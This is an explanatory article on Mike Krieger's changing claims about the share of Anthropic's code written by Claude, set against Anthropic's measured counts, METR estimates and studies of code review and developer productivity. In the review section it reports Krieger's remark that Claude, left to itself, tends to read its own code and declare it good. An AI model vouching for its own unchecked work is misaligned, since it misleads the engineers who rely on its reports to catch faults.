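# Mike Krieger on Claude writing Anthropic's code

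## What Krieger said about how much code Claude writes

Mike Krieger is a software engineer who co-founded the photo-sharing service Instagram and later led product development at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In interviews and talks from mid-2025 onward, he said that Claude was writing much of Anthropic's own software. His figures rose from "over half" to "effectively 100%" in eight months, but they were shares of different things. Podcast digests also credited him with a 90% figure that came from someone else.

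Krieger started Instagram with Kevin Systrom. In Every's 2026 podcast interview *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, he recalled that the two had worked for almost a year on an earlier app, Burbn, and then took about three months to build what became Instagram. He added that Claude had recently rebuilt Burbn for him in about two hours. The pair later founded Artifact, a news recommendation app, and gave it up in 2024. That May he joined Anthropic as chief product officer, when its product and engineering staff numbered about 30. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) still gave that as his title in October 2025. By then the product organisation had grown to several hundred, and he had told Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that he wanted to leave and start another company. According to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, he stayed to run Anthropic Labs, which prototypes new products,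 and moved there around January 2026. So in 2025 he was an executive who estimated what his engineers did and built some things himself at weekends, but by 2026 building with Claude was his job.

### From request to merge

Most of the confusion about Krieger's numbers arises because changes can be counted at more than one stage on their way into a company's software.

An engineer starts by telling Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, what to change. Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them and runs tests. The engineer or the agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code. Once a person or a model has reviewed and approved it, the change joins the merge queue, an automated line where changes wait to be tested and merged. Krieger described the queue as the line "to get your change accepted by the system that then deploys into production".

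People and Claude can both contribute to a single pull request. In *Claude Code*, a May 2025 episode of the podcast Latent Space, the tool's lead engineer, Boris Cherny, described an automatic check in which Claude looked for spelling mistakes or comments that no longer matched the tool's code, and added corrections to the same pull request. The product manager, Cat Wu, said that whoever merged a change remained responsible for it, however much of it Claude had written. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a later division of labour in which Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review where their expertise matters.

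The "AI-written share" can mean a share of pull requests or a share of lines, and the two can differ widely. For example, if Claude opened seven pull requests of 20 lines each and people wrote three of 400 lines each, Claude would have 70% of the pull requests but about 10% of the lines. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the lines was probably higher than its share of the pull requests, since Krieger said that Claude was producing pull requests too large for most people to review line by line. The share also depends on which product is measured, because some teams at Anthropic used Claude far more than others.

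### Two estimates in one interview

In late May 2025, the week Anthropic launched Claude 4, Krieger told Lenny Rachitsky in an interview that "over half of our pull requests are Claude Code generated", then raised the figure to "probably over 70%". Rachitsky published the interview on 5 June on Lenny's Podcast, his show about product management.

Those lines appear in the montage of clips that opens the episode, where editing has removed some of their context. The montage plays a remark about the Claude Code team, from about sixteen minutes into the conversation, then one about the merge queue, from about fourteen minutes in, and then these lines. The neighbouring sentences are therefore a poor guide to whose pull requests "our" refers to. The natural reading is Anthropic as a whole, and most listeners took it that way. Krieger did not say what made a pull request "Claude Code generated",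 for instance whether one that an engineer had partly rewritten by hand would still count.

Krieger's second estimate was for a single product, Claude Code. Rachitsky asked how much of it had been written with Claude Code itself. "I would be shocked if it wasn't 95% plus," Krieger replied, adding that he would have to ask "Boris and the other tech leads". He called the number a guess and promised to come back with the real figure.

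He had reasons for guessing high. Claude Code is written in TypeScript, which few people at Anthropic used; most of the company's other code was in Python, with some in Go and Rust. The day before, he had seen a colleague who knew no TypeScript describe an annoyance to Claude and have a pull request ready within an hour. Contributions like that would raise Claude's share of the code. They are also a reason not to apply the 95% to the rest of Anthropic, because the team was building its own tool and working, in his words, in "the most futuristic way" of any in the company.

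Cherny, to whom Krieger deferred, had given a lower number that same month. On Latent Space he put Claude's share of the product's code at "maybe like 80, 90%". He preferred to do some jobs by hand, such as an intricate reorganisation of how the program stores its data, because he had strong opinions about the result and found it easier to experiment than to explain. The share may have risen between the two recordings, but they were close together. Both figures were estimates, and the more cautious one came from Cherny, the engineer closer to the code.

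### Where the 90% came from

About twelve minutes into the interview, Rachitsky said he had seen people at Anthropic, including Krieger, share figures "from 70% to 90%". He added that an "engineer lead" he did not name had put it at roughly 90% of the company's code. He then asked how product development had changed "in a world where 90% of your code is written by AI".

Krieger answered the question without commenting on the number. He said that the role of engineering had changed a lot but that the mix of people who make a product had not. He presumably didn't find the figure absurd, since he didn't object to it, but he didn't assert it either. When he gave a company-wide figure of his own, it was "over 70%" of pull requests.

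Cherny is the most likely source. He led the engineering of Claude Code, he had just given a range with 90% at the top, and the dates fit. If Rachitsky did have him in mind, then by the time Krieger heard the figure, the top of Cherny's range had become the estimate, and a figure for one product was being applied to the whole company. The 90% figure was already familiar because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

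The way the episode was packaged also contributed to the misattribution. Rachitsky's introduction calls the 90% "now true at Anthropic", and the montage begins with his voice saying "90% of your code roughly is written by AI now" before cutting straight to Krieger. Viewers can tell the two men apart, but the captions of the YouTube recording, Lenny's Podcast's *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next* (2025), have no speaker labels in the montage, so host and guest read as one continuous speech. A person or program summarising the captions would naturally take the 90% for Krieger's.

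The show notes at Lenny's Newsletter, also titled *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next*, give the figure in two forms. The list of topics includes how Anthropic uses AI to write "90-95% of code for some products", which is close to what Cherny and Krieger had said about Claude Code. The takeaways further down give it as "90% of Claude's code", without qualifying the figure or attributing it to anyone. The same takeaway attributes to Krieger the view that most companies will get there within a year. In the exchange about the 90%, however, Rachitsky says that most companies will get there, and Krieger's "a year from now" refers to how people will build and ship software.

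Later accounts attributed the 90% figure to Krieger more directly. Podcast Insider, which sells episode summaries, wrote that "Mike reveals how 90% of the code at Anthropic is now generated by AI". PM Genome's *Mike Krieger*, a profile drawn from the interview, gives 90% as the AI-written share of the company's code, but what Krieger "reveals" there is a figure of over 70% of pull requests. Only the pull request figure came from Krieger. The two figures are compatible if Claude's pull requests were longer than other people's.

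### From "almost entirely" to "effectively 100%"

Krieger next spoke about Claude's share of the code on Silicon Valley Girl's *Anthropic CPO* (2025), a podcast by Marina Mogilko. The episode came out on 19 September, but he mentions having launched Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, earlier that week, which puts the recording in late August. This time he gave no percentage. He said of the products furthest along, such as Claude Code, that "almost entirely the development of that is using Claude to develop Claude". In June he had only guessed, and now he stated the claim plainly, but "almost entirely" means about the same as "95% plus". The new wording was also looser, since "using Claude to develop" could cover an engineer who asks Claude for a plan and types part of the code. Krieger had written some code for the Chrome extension himself, in two free hours on a business trip.

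A month later Cherny, the head of Claude Code and the person best placed to give a figure, told NPR that "most code is written by Claude Code" but declined to give a percentage, in a story that Michigan Public (2025) carried on 21 October. "We're still working on the science," he said, so as to be able to give a precise number. Well after the June interview, Anthropic still had no figure that he was ready to stand behind in public, which is a reason for caution about the earlier estimates, including his own.

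By the new year, the estimates were no longer cautious. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 29 January that Cherny put the company's figure at "pretty much 100%". On 3 February, Krieger, listed as Lead of Anthropic Labs by Cisco's *Enterprise & AI*, told Cisco's Jeetu Patel at the Cisco AI Summit, "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing" (ITPro, *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*).

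This is his strongest statement, but he qualified it twice. He said "most products", without naming the exceptions, and "effectively", which allows for some code written by hand. He was talking about who writes the code, which is only part of the work, and he went straight on to say that Anthropic had built "scaffolds" around Claude so that people could trust the result. ITPro's account of the talk gives no count to support the 100%. Cherny's similar figure from the week before adds little support, because the two are colleagues and were probably drawing on the same information.

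In the same conversation Krieger said that "Claude is now writing Claude", and ITPro based its headline on the phrase. By Krieger's account, Claude was writing the code of Anthropic's products. The model itself is produced by training, in which a program adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody writes those numbers line by line.

### "60 something percent" in 2026

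In the summer of 2026, an interviewer again suggested a figure, this time a lower one. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers, the host was asking Krieger about Claude Tag, a tool that lets staff give Claude a task by mentioning it in a shared chat. In the transcript, AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), the host remarks that this is "how 60 something percent of your code is written today", and Krieger says "Yeah." He says it again a few seconds later, when the host talks about shipping one app with 3,000 flags, so it is hard to tell whether he was agreeing or only showing that he was listening. He went on to say in his own words that most use of Claude inside Anthropic now went through tagging.

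The 65% figure covers only work that arrives through one tool. Claude also writes code when an engineer uses Claude Code directly, so the figure does not mean that Claude's share had fallen from 100%. Sources also differ on what it counts. Anthropic (2026), announcing an online event for 9 July, wrote that Claude Tag "now opens roughly 65% of our pull requests". The Decoder reported the company as saying that 65 percent of the product team's code came from an internal version of the tool. The first is a share of pull requests across Anthropic, and the second is a share of code on one team. The host described the figure as a share of code across Anthropic.

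Krieger also said in that talk that he had Claude translate a Labs project, a couple of hundred thousand lines of code, from Python into TypeScript over a weekend, and that the finished version was ready on Monday. The unit used to measure code can matter a lot, because a job of that size could outweigh months of ordinary changes in a count of lines but might count as only one pull request.

| Date | Number | What was counted | How sure he sounded |
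|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | Over half, "probably over 70%" | Pull requests, apparently across Anthropic | Firm on "over half", unsure of the 70% |
| 5 June 2025 | "95% plus" | Claude Code's own code | Confident, then called it a guess |
| 19 September 2025 | "Almost entirely", no percentage | Development work on Claude Code | Stated as fact |
| 3 February 2026 | "Effectively 100%" | Writing of code for "most products" | Stated as fact, with room for exceptions |
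| Summer 2026 | "60 something percent" (the host's figure) | Code written through Claude Tag | Said only "Yeah" |

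## How the numbers compare with Anthropic's own counts

A year after Krieger's interview with Rachitsky, Anthropic published a measured figure for Claude's share of its code, with notes on the method. The figure was more than 80% for May 2026, lower than the "effectively 100%" Krieger gave for most products in February. By September it was above 90%. Most of the gaps between these numbers exist because people counted different things, but at least one of Krieger's claims looks too high however the code is counted.

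### The published counts

The May figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much of AI development is now done by AI. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 to over 80% fifteen months later. Engineers merged about the same number of lines per day each year from 2021 to 2024. That number began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting snippets for people to paste, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level.

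The essay's introduction gives 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the same multiple, but the 2024 baseline makes more sense. Output was flat until then, so any earlier year would give the same multiple, whereas including 2025 would raise the baseline and shrink the multiple.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that the 80% is the share of lines merged to production, the software in live use, that its records can attribute to Claude. Those records have gaps, so some lines Claude wrote are counted in the other 20%. That 20% also includes code that other programs generated automatically, so it is better read as an upper limit on what people wrote. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote, and a different rule for such lines could move the share either way.

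The later figures come from Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Anthropic's is dated 26 October 2026. The French trade publication LeMagIT reported the 90% figure the next day in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), whose headline refers to Claude's code rather than Anthropic's. An amended version of the prospectus followed on 2 November. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the amended version that Claude was the author of more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Europa Press reported no method of attribution for either number.

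Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took the quarterly multiples from Anthropic's June essay, which were 2.5 at the end of 2025, 5.8 in early 2026 and 8.0 in the spring. A rise from 8 to 45 would mean that output grew more than fivefold over the summer. Better models, and agents that work for hours unattended, could account for part of that, but the two counts may also measure different things. For the June chart, Anthropic divided its code by everyone who had contributed any in the past twelve months, whereas the filing gives a figure per "engineer". If the second group leaves out people who contribute only now and then, the same amount of code produces a higher number. Code "contributed" could also be a wider category than lines merged to production. It is therefore safer to treat 8 and 45 as separate measurements than as a trend.

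### Why Krieger's numbers differ

Krieger's company-wide figure in 2025 was a share of pull requests, which can be well below Claude's share of lines. If Claude opens 70% of pull requests and they are on average four times as long as the ones people write, they contain about 90% of the lines.

Counting scripts also changes the share. In the same footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that its leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, and explains that their estimates include scripts and experimental code. A researcher may ask Claude for a short program that draws one chart, look at the chart and throw the program away. Code like that never reaches production, so a count of merged lines excludes it. Neither way of counting is wrong, but including this code raises Claude's share because it is the code people have least reason to write themselves.

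This doesn't fully justify the "effectively 100%". In late January 2026, when Cherny put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a range of 70% to 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code. Krieger made his claim about "most products" five days later. The Claude Code team had gone furthest in using Claude, so if its product was at 90%, others were unlikely to be at 100%. Perhaps Krieger didn't count the last tenth because he regarded it as automatically generated code. More likely he was rounding up, or describing how the work felt to people who had stopped typing code.

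In 2025, Krieger guessed "95% plus" for Claude Code and Cherny guessed "80, 90%." Eight months after Krieger's guess, the official figure from the spokesperson was about 90%, so Cherny's guess looks better in hindsight. By January 2026 Cherny had given up coding by hand, and he told Fortune that AI wrote all of his code, but he is only one engineer and not a typical one.

### How much code people still write

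Anthropic's figures show that the total amount of code grew a lot, so "Claude writes 80% of the code" doesn't imply that engineers write only a fifth of what they used to.

An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them handwritten, would merge 800 a day in 2026 at eight times the output. If Claude wrote at least 80% of those lines, people wrote at most 160, or 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Handwritten code would have fallen only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. At 45 times the output, the share would have to be nearly 98%.

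The true amounts are probably well below these upper limits. With 45 times the output and a 90% share, the limit is 450 lines a day, but it is implausible that Anthropic's engineers type four or five times as much as they did in 2024. One employee quoted in the June essay had not written any code for about five months. Either Claude's share was well above 90% by September, or much of the remaining code was automatically generated or written by Claude but not credited to it in the records. Handwritten code has probably fallen a great deal at Anthropic, but we can't tell by how much from the published shares.

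The figures do show that most of Claude's code is additional. Output is eight times its 2024 level, so at least seven-eighths of the lines go beyond what engineers used to produce, whoever wrote them. Some of this is work that people would never have got round to. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Those fixes raised Claude's share of the code without replacing work that anyone was doing.

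### Amodei's 90% prediction

An older dispute also centres on the difference between merged code and all code. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. As a forecast about the software industry, this was badly wrong. In January 2026 Fortune cited a figure of about 30% for Microsoft, from April 2025, and a similar one for Salesforce. It also cited a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that Americans posted on GitHub.

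It is harder to say whether the prediction came true at Anthropic itself. In autumn 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it had, calling this "absolutely true". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published seven months after the prediction, he estimated that AI was writing "more like 50%" of merged lines across the company. He thought the figure would be closer to 90% if one-off scripts counted, and that a minority of teams had reached 90% for merged lines alone. He based this on his understanding of the situation rather than a count, but Anthropic made the same distinction between merged code and scripts in its footnote the following June to explain why its measured share was lower than its leaders' estimates.

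Greenblatt's 50% also fits the later figures, which rise to 70–90% in January 2026, over 80% in May and over 90% in September. Anthropic therefore probably reached 90% of merged code about a year after the latest date Amodei predicted. The second half of the prediction also failed, since people or other programs still wrote up to a fifth of the merged lines two months after its deadline. Amodei was right about the direction and much closer on the timing than a sceptic in early 2025 would have guessed, but "absolutely true" did not accurately describe the company's code in 2025.

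The 50% figure is harder to reconcile with what Krieger said. If Claude generated over 70% of pull requests in May 2025 but only half of the lines that autumn, its pull requests must have been less than half as long as the others on average, but Krieger described them as unusually large. One of the two estimates may have been inaccurate, or many of the pull requests Krieger counted as "Claude Code generated" may have contained a lot of handwritten code.

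Greenblatt also guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people churn out code of very low value. A reader who replied on Redwood Research's blog found this surprising because Greenblatt was counting code committed to the relevant repositories, the shared stores of code. Such a count ought to leave out much of the throwaway code. The objection has some force, but people may still commit code that has little value.

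### From more code to more research

Kwa estimated how much more research eight times as much code would produce. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is the product of two inputs, code and all other work, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If researchers used to spend half their time on each, output grows with the square root of each input. If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output is then √8, or about 2.8, times as high.

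Output ends up close to 2.8 times what it was whether or not code can stand in for the other work. If it can't, extra code is worth little and researchers would shift their time to other things, so they could have merged eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That would free up a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace the other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time on coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise.

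The weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024, because models can be wordy. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83 would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4 and the gain in output to about 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush thought that wordiness and low-value code together might leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, which in Kwa's simple model would make researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, and others at METR disagreed with him.

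Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, for its small sample and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence of how much risk there was.

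More productive researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labour and computing power in roughly equal parts. Under that rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast. This would explain how Anthropic could report a large rise in code but state in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its overall rate of progress.

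### Who leads the work

Building an AI model involves writing code, but also deciding what to build, choosing which experiments to run, and judging whether the results mean anything. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of this work Claude was doing. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and promised to publish such measures regularly. The estimate was for August, up from under 1% in February.

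Leading here means reaching the level Anthropic labels AL4 on its own scale, with people still supervising. iProfesional's *Claude participa en el 26% del desarrollo de nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reported that Claude played some role in a much larger share of research and development, more than 90%. So at about the time Claude was writing nine-tenths of the company's code, it was leading about a quarter of the work. The 26% is also less reliable than the code share, because Anthropic's own models did the rating.

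An experiment in the June essay suggests that Claude had become good at spotting researchers' mistakes but was still much worse than researchers at their best. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred the choice of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the person's move had been strong, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time.

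On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. This estimate is a much better guide to the effect of Claude's work than a count of lines, because it measures how quickly the models improve. A doubling is also far smaller than 45. However, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which AI handles best.

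Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. The problem is general. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observed that evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

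## Review, merging and the changed work of engineers

Krieger predicted how engineers' work would change before he put a number on Claude's share of the code. In *Mike Krieger, Instagram Co-Founder & Anthropic CPO*, an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC released on 3 March 2025, he predicted that in three years engineers would be having the right ideas, designing how people would use a product, delegating the work correctly and "figuring out how to review things at scale". He thought reviewers would need help, either from AI or from a comeback of static analysis, in which a program checks code for faults without running it. Windows Central's *Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger claims software engineers will only review AI-generated code* reports the forecast at length, but its headline overstates it, since review was one of four jobs he listed.

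Three months later, some of this was already happening at Anthropic, and writing code was no longer the slowest step.

### Before and after the code

Krieger told Lenny's Podcast that Claude had produced so many pull requests that Anthropic "had to completely re-architect" its merge queue. He compared the experience to *The Goal*, Eliyahu Goldratt's business novel about a factory, in which speeding up any step except the slowest achieves little.

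Two changes can each pass their tests alone but fail when combined, as when one engineer renames a function while another adds code that uses the old name. A merge queue is meant to catch these failures by testing each change on top of those ahead of it.

A hypothetical example shows how sharply delays can rise as a queue nears capacity. Suppose a test takes ten minutes on average and the queue handles one change at a time, so it clears six an hour. In the simplest model, changes arrive at random and test times vary at random. The average time a change spends waiting and being tested, in hours, is 1 divided by the difference between hourly capacity and hourly arrivals. With three arrivals an hour that is 20 minutes, with five it is an hour, and with five and a half it is two hours. With seven, the backlog grows by about one change an hour for as long as that rate continues. If every test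 took exactly ten minutes, the average at five arrivals an hour would fall to 35 minutes, but the backlog would still grow at seven.

A queue that falls behind during the day can catch up at night if everyone has gone home. Agents take away some of that slack by opening pull requests overnight. Cherny said he wakes up many mornings to pull requests that Claude came up with by itself, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

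Krieger didn't explain how Anthropic redesigned its queue, but a common remedy is to test changes in batches. If four changes pass one ten-minute test together, the queue clears 24 an hour instead of six. If one of the four is faulty, the whole batch fails, and the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. The queue can then test the first pair, then a single change from the pair that contains the fault, and so on. Finding the faulty change and merging the other three takes three or four test runs in all, so that batch is hardly faster than testing one at a time. Batching is still faster overall if failures are rare. When each change has a 5% chance of failing, about 81% of batches of four pass at the first attempt, and the queue gets through roughly 15 changes an hour. A batch of ten would pass only 60% of the time.

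Krieger also found a bottleneck in deciding what to build and getting people to agree on it, before any code was written. He was trying to give teams a "minimum viable strategy", enough direction to start work without waiting for him, and admitted he hadn't got it right yet. Easier coding made the problem worse in one respect. In his 2026 interview with Every, he said that one Labs team had "way overbuilt" the first version of a product because each extra feature was only a pull request's worth of work. The features combined in so many ways that the team struggled to test them or explain them to new users. Labs now reviews every project every two weeks, and Krieger said it had shut projects down in basically every cycle.

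### What people still read

A company can fix a merge queue with better software and more machines, but review is harder to speed up because it takes people's attention.

In June 2025 Krieger said that the Claude Code team had begun by reviewing pull requests line by line, as any other team would. It then found that Claude was "generally right" and that its pull requests were too big for most people to read that way. The team switched to having "a different Claude" review the code, after which a person did something closer to acceptance testing, trying out the change to see whether it did what it should. Such testing is a good way to find a button that doesn't work, but a poor way to find out that the code behind it duplicates something written last month.

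Krieger said the approach had gone well so far, but he could imagine it "going off the rails" and leaving a codebase that people couldn't maintain and even Claude couldn't understand. That hadn't happened, but Claude Code had been public for only about four months, and this kind of damage builds up slowly.

By February 2026 he sounded more confident in the reviewer. He called Claude a "super tough grader" in the conversation that ITPro reported. When he put up a pull request, Claude would list security vulnerabilities and suggest ways to restructure the code. He was warier of Claude when it had written the code itself. He told Every that, left to itself, Claude tends to read its own work and declare it good, and that his response was "you wrote the code. I don't trust you". He now tells it to prove that a feature works, first to itself and then to him, before it opens a pull request.

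When Krieger asked why a pull request did one thing rather than another, he often found that Claude had picked an option, probably a reasonable one, and the engineer hadn't noticed there was a choice. Enough of these unnoticed choices add up to what he called a "tower of assumptions". He therefore wants "proof of thoughtfulness" from engineers who change the core of a system. One engineer told Krieger that he had studied Claude's work in advance so he could answer questions about it.

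At the AI Engineer World's Fair in the summer of 2026, Krieger said Anthropic was "definitely still bottlenecked on reviews", especially for changes to a system's architecture, according to the transcript from AI Engineer. He said a colleague who received 2,000 lines of code might reply, "It looks like code to me", and that more time for review wouldn't be enough because the limit is people's ability to understand what a change does.

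Krieger's colleagues started to send each other written explanations, which Claude Code produces as a separate document. These set out a change's purpose and trade-offs, which the colleagues then discuss. Krieger admitted that he doesn't read every line of the pull requests he receives. He asks Claude about the code and has it investigate. The team checks purely cosmetic changes less closely and, if one turns out badly, will "fix forward" by correcting it with another change. This is a sensible way to ration attention, since a badly designed database can take months to fix, far longer than a badly placed button. Relying on the written explanations is riskier, because if Claude misunderstood the task, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

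Delegation had also gone beyond single tasks. In Claude Tag, colleagues can see one another's requests and learn what to ask for. Krieger had watched someone make Claude responsible for a whole part of the codebase, with instructions to monitor a feedback channel and fix the problems it found. He realised he had been using Claude Tag as little more than Claude Code in a chat window. With a standing instruction like that, nobody requests the individual changes, so the reviewer may be the first person to consider whether a change should be made at all.

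Other organisations have different rules for human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human review of code. It also cites guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, that require a person to review every pull request. Simon Willison, an independent developer who no longer types about 95% of the code he produces, identifies testing as the bottleneck instead in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*.

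### Whether developers got faster

Krieger assumed that Claude speeds engineers up. METR (2026) has run two trials to measure whether AI does this for experienced open-source developers, with less clear results. In both trials, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected to save time.

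The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many of the people and tasks that AI helps most were left out of the trial. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The time records were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. The evidence therefore supports Krieger more than it did in the month he spoke to Rachitsky, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

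Results also vary a lot between companies. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 25% of organisations reported at least doubling their productivity and 30% reported a fall. A trial that times individual tasks can't show whether an hour saved writing code adds an hour to its review.

### What happened to review elsewhere

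The closest outside parallel to Anthropic is a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Its developers used Claude Code and a rival tool, Cursor, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

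It reached its target after ten months, although in their main estimate the researchers attributed a gain of only about 1.5 times to AI. The gain averaged 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. Claude Code, a new product with new code, is at the favourable end of that range.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to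 get from the first human review to the merge.

Quality did not collapse, and the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But engineers only undo a change when they notice a fault, and this measure would not detect the decay Krieger worried about, in which the code keeps working but becomes harder to understand.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports a much higher figure for the delay, 91% more review time on teams that use AI heavily. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) repeats that figure. The 20% estimate deserves more weight because the researchers compared similar pull requests and weren't selling anything.

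Studies of public repositories disagree even about the direction:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than people's, though four of the five drew more comments.
- *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests typically took longer to merge.
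- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

Part of the explanation may be that many agent-written changes get hardly any scrutiny. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), half of them receive no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones, and they merge several times faster. Agents may also get easier tasks. A short merge time can therefore mean that the code was good, the task was small or nobody checked it. This also makes it hard to interpret an earlier finding, cited in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code.

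The survey by Newman and colleagues drew 2,590 responses at one large software company in July and August 2026, and the team also interviewed 24 developers. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Krieger described the same change at Anthropic. Reviewers didn't entirely choose this shift, because 60% met oversized pull requests more often than before AI, and 47% more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

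The survey is also relevant to Krieger's written explanations. Among developers, 47% said missing context in pull request descriptions had become rarer, while 20% said it had become more common. But 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify their own changes, against 26% who said less often. This suggests that a good explanation from Claude is no evidence that the engineer understands the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Reviewers used to go easier on colleagues with a good record, but one told the interviewers that he now had to check every pull request as if an intern had written it.

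Using AI to review didn't solve the problem of volume. Most respondents thought it made their own reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because people with the most to review were the most likely to use AI. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so the result doesn't favor their employer. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found mixed results, with reliance on AI reviewers associated with shorter delays in some groups of projects and longer delays in others.

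### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests more directly whether engineers now delegate. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

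Knowing the subject still helped. Claude took about 12 actions in response to one prompt from an expert, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in a success that the model could verify 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or better.

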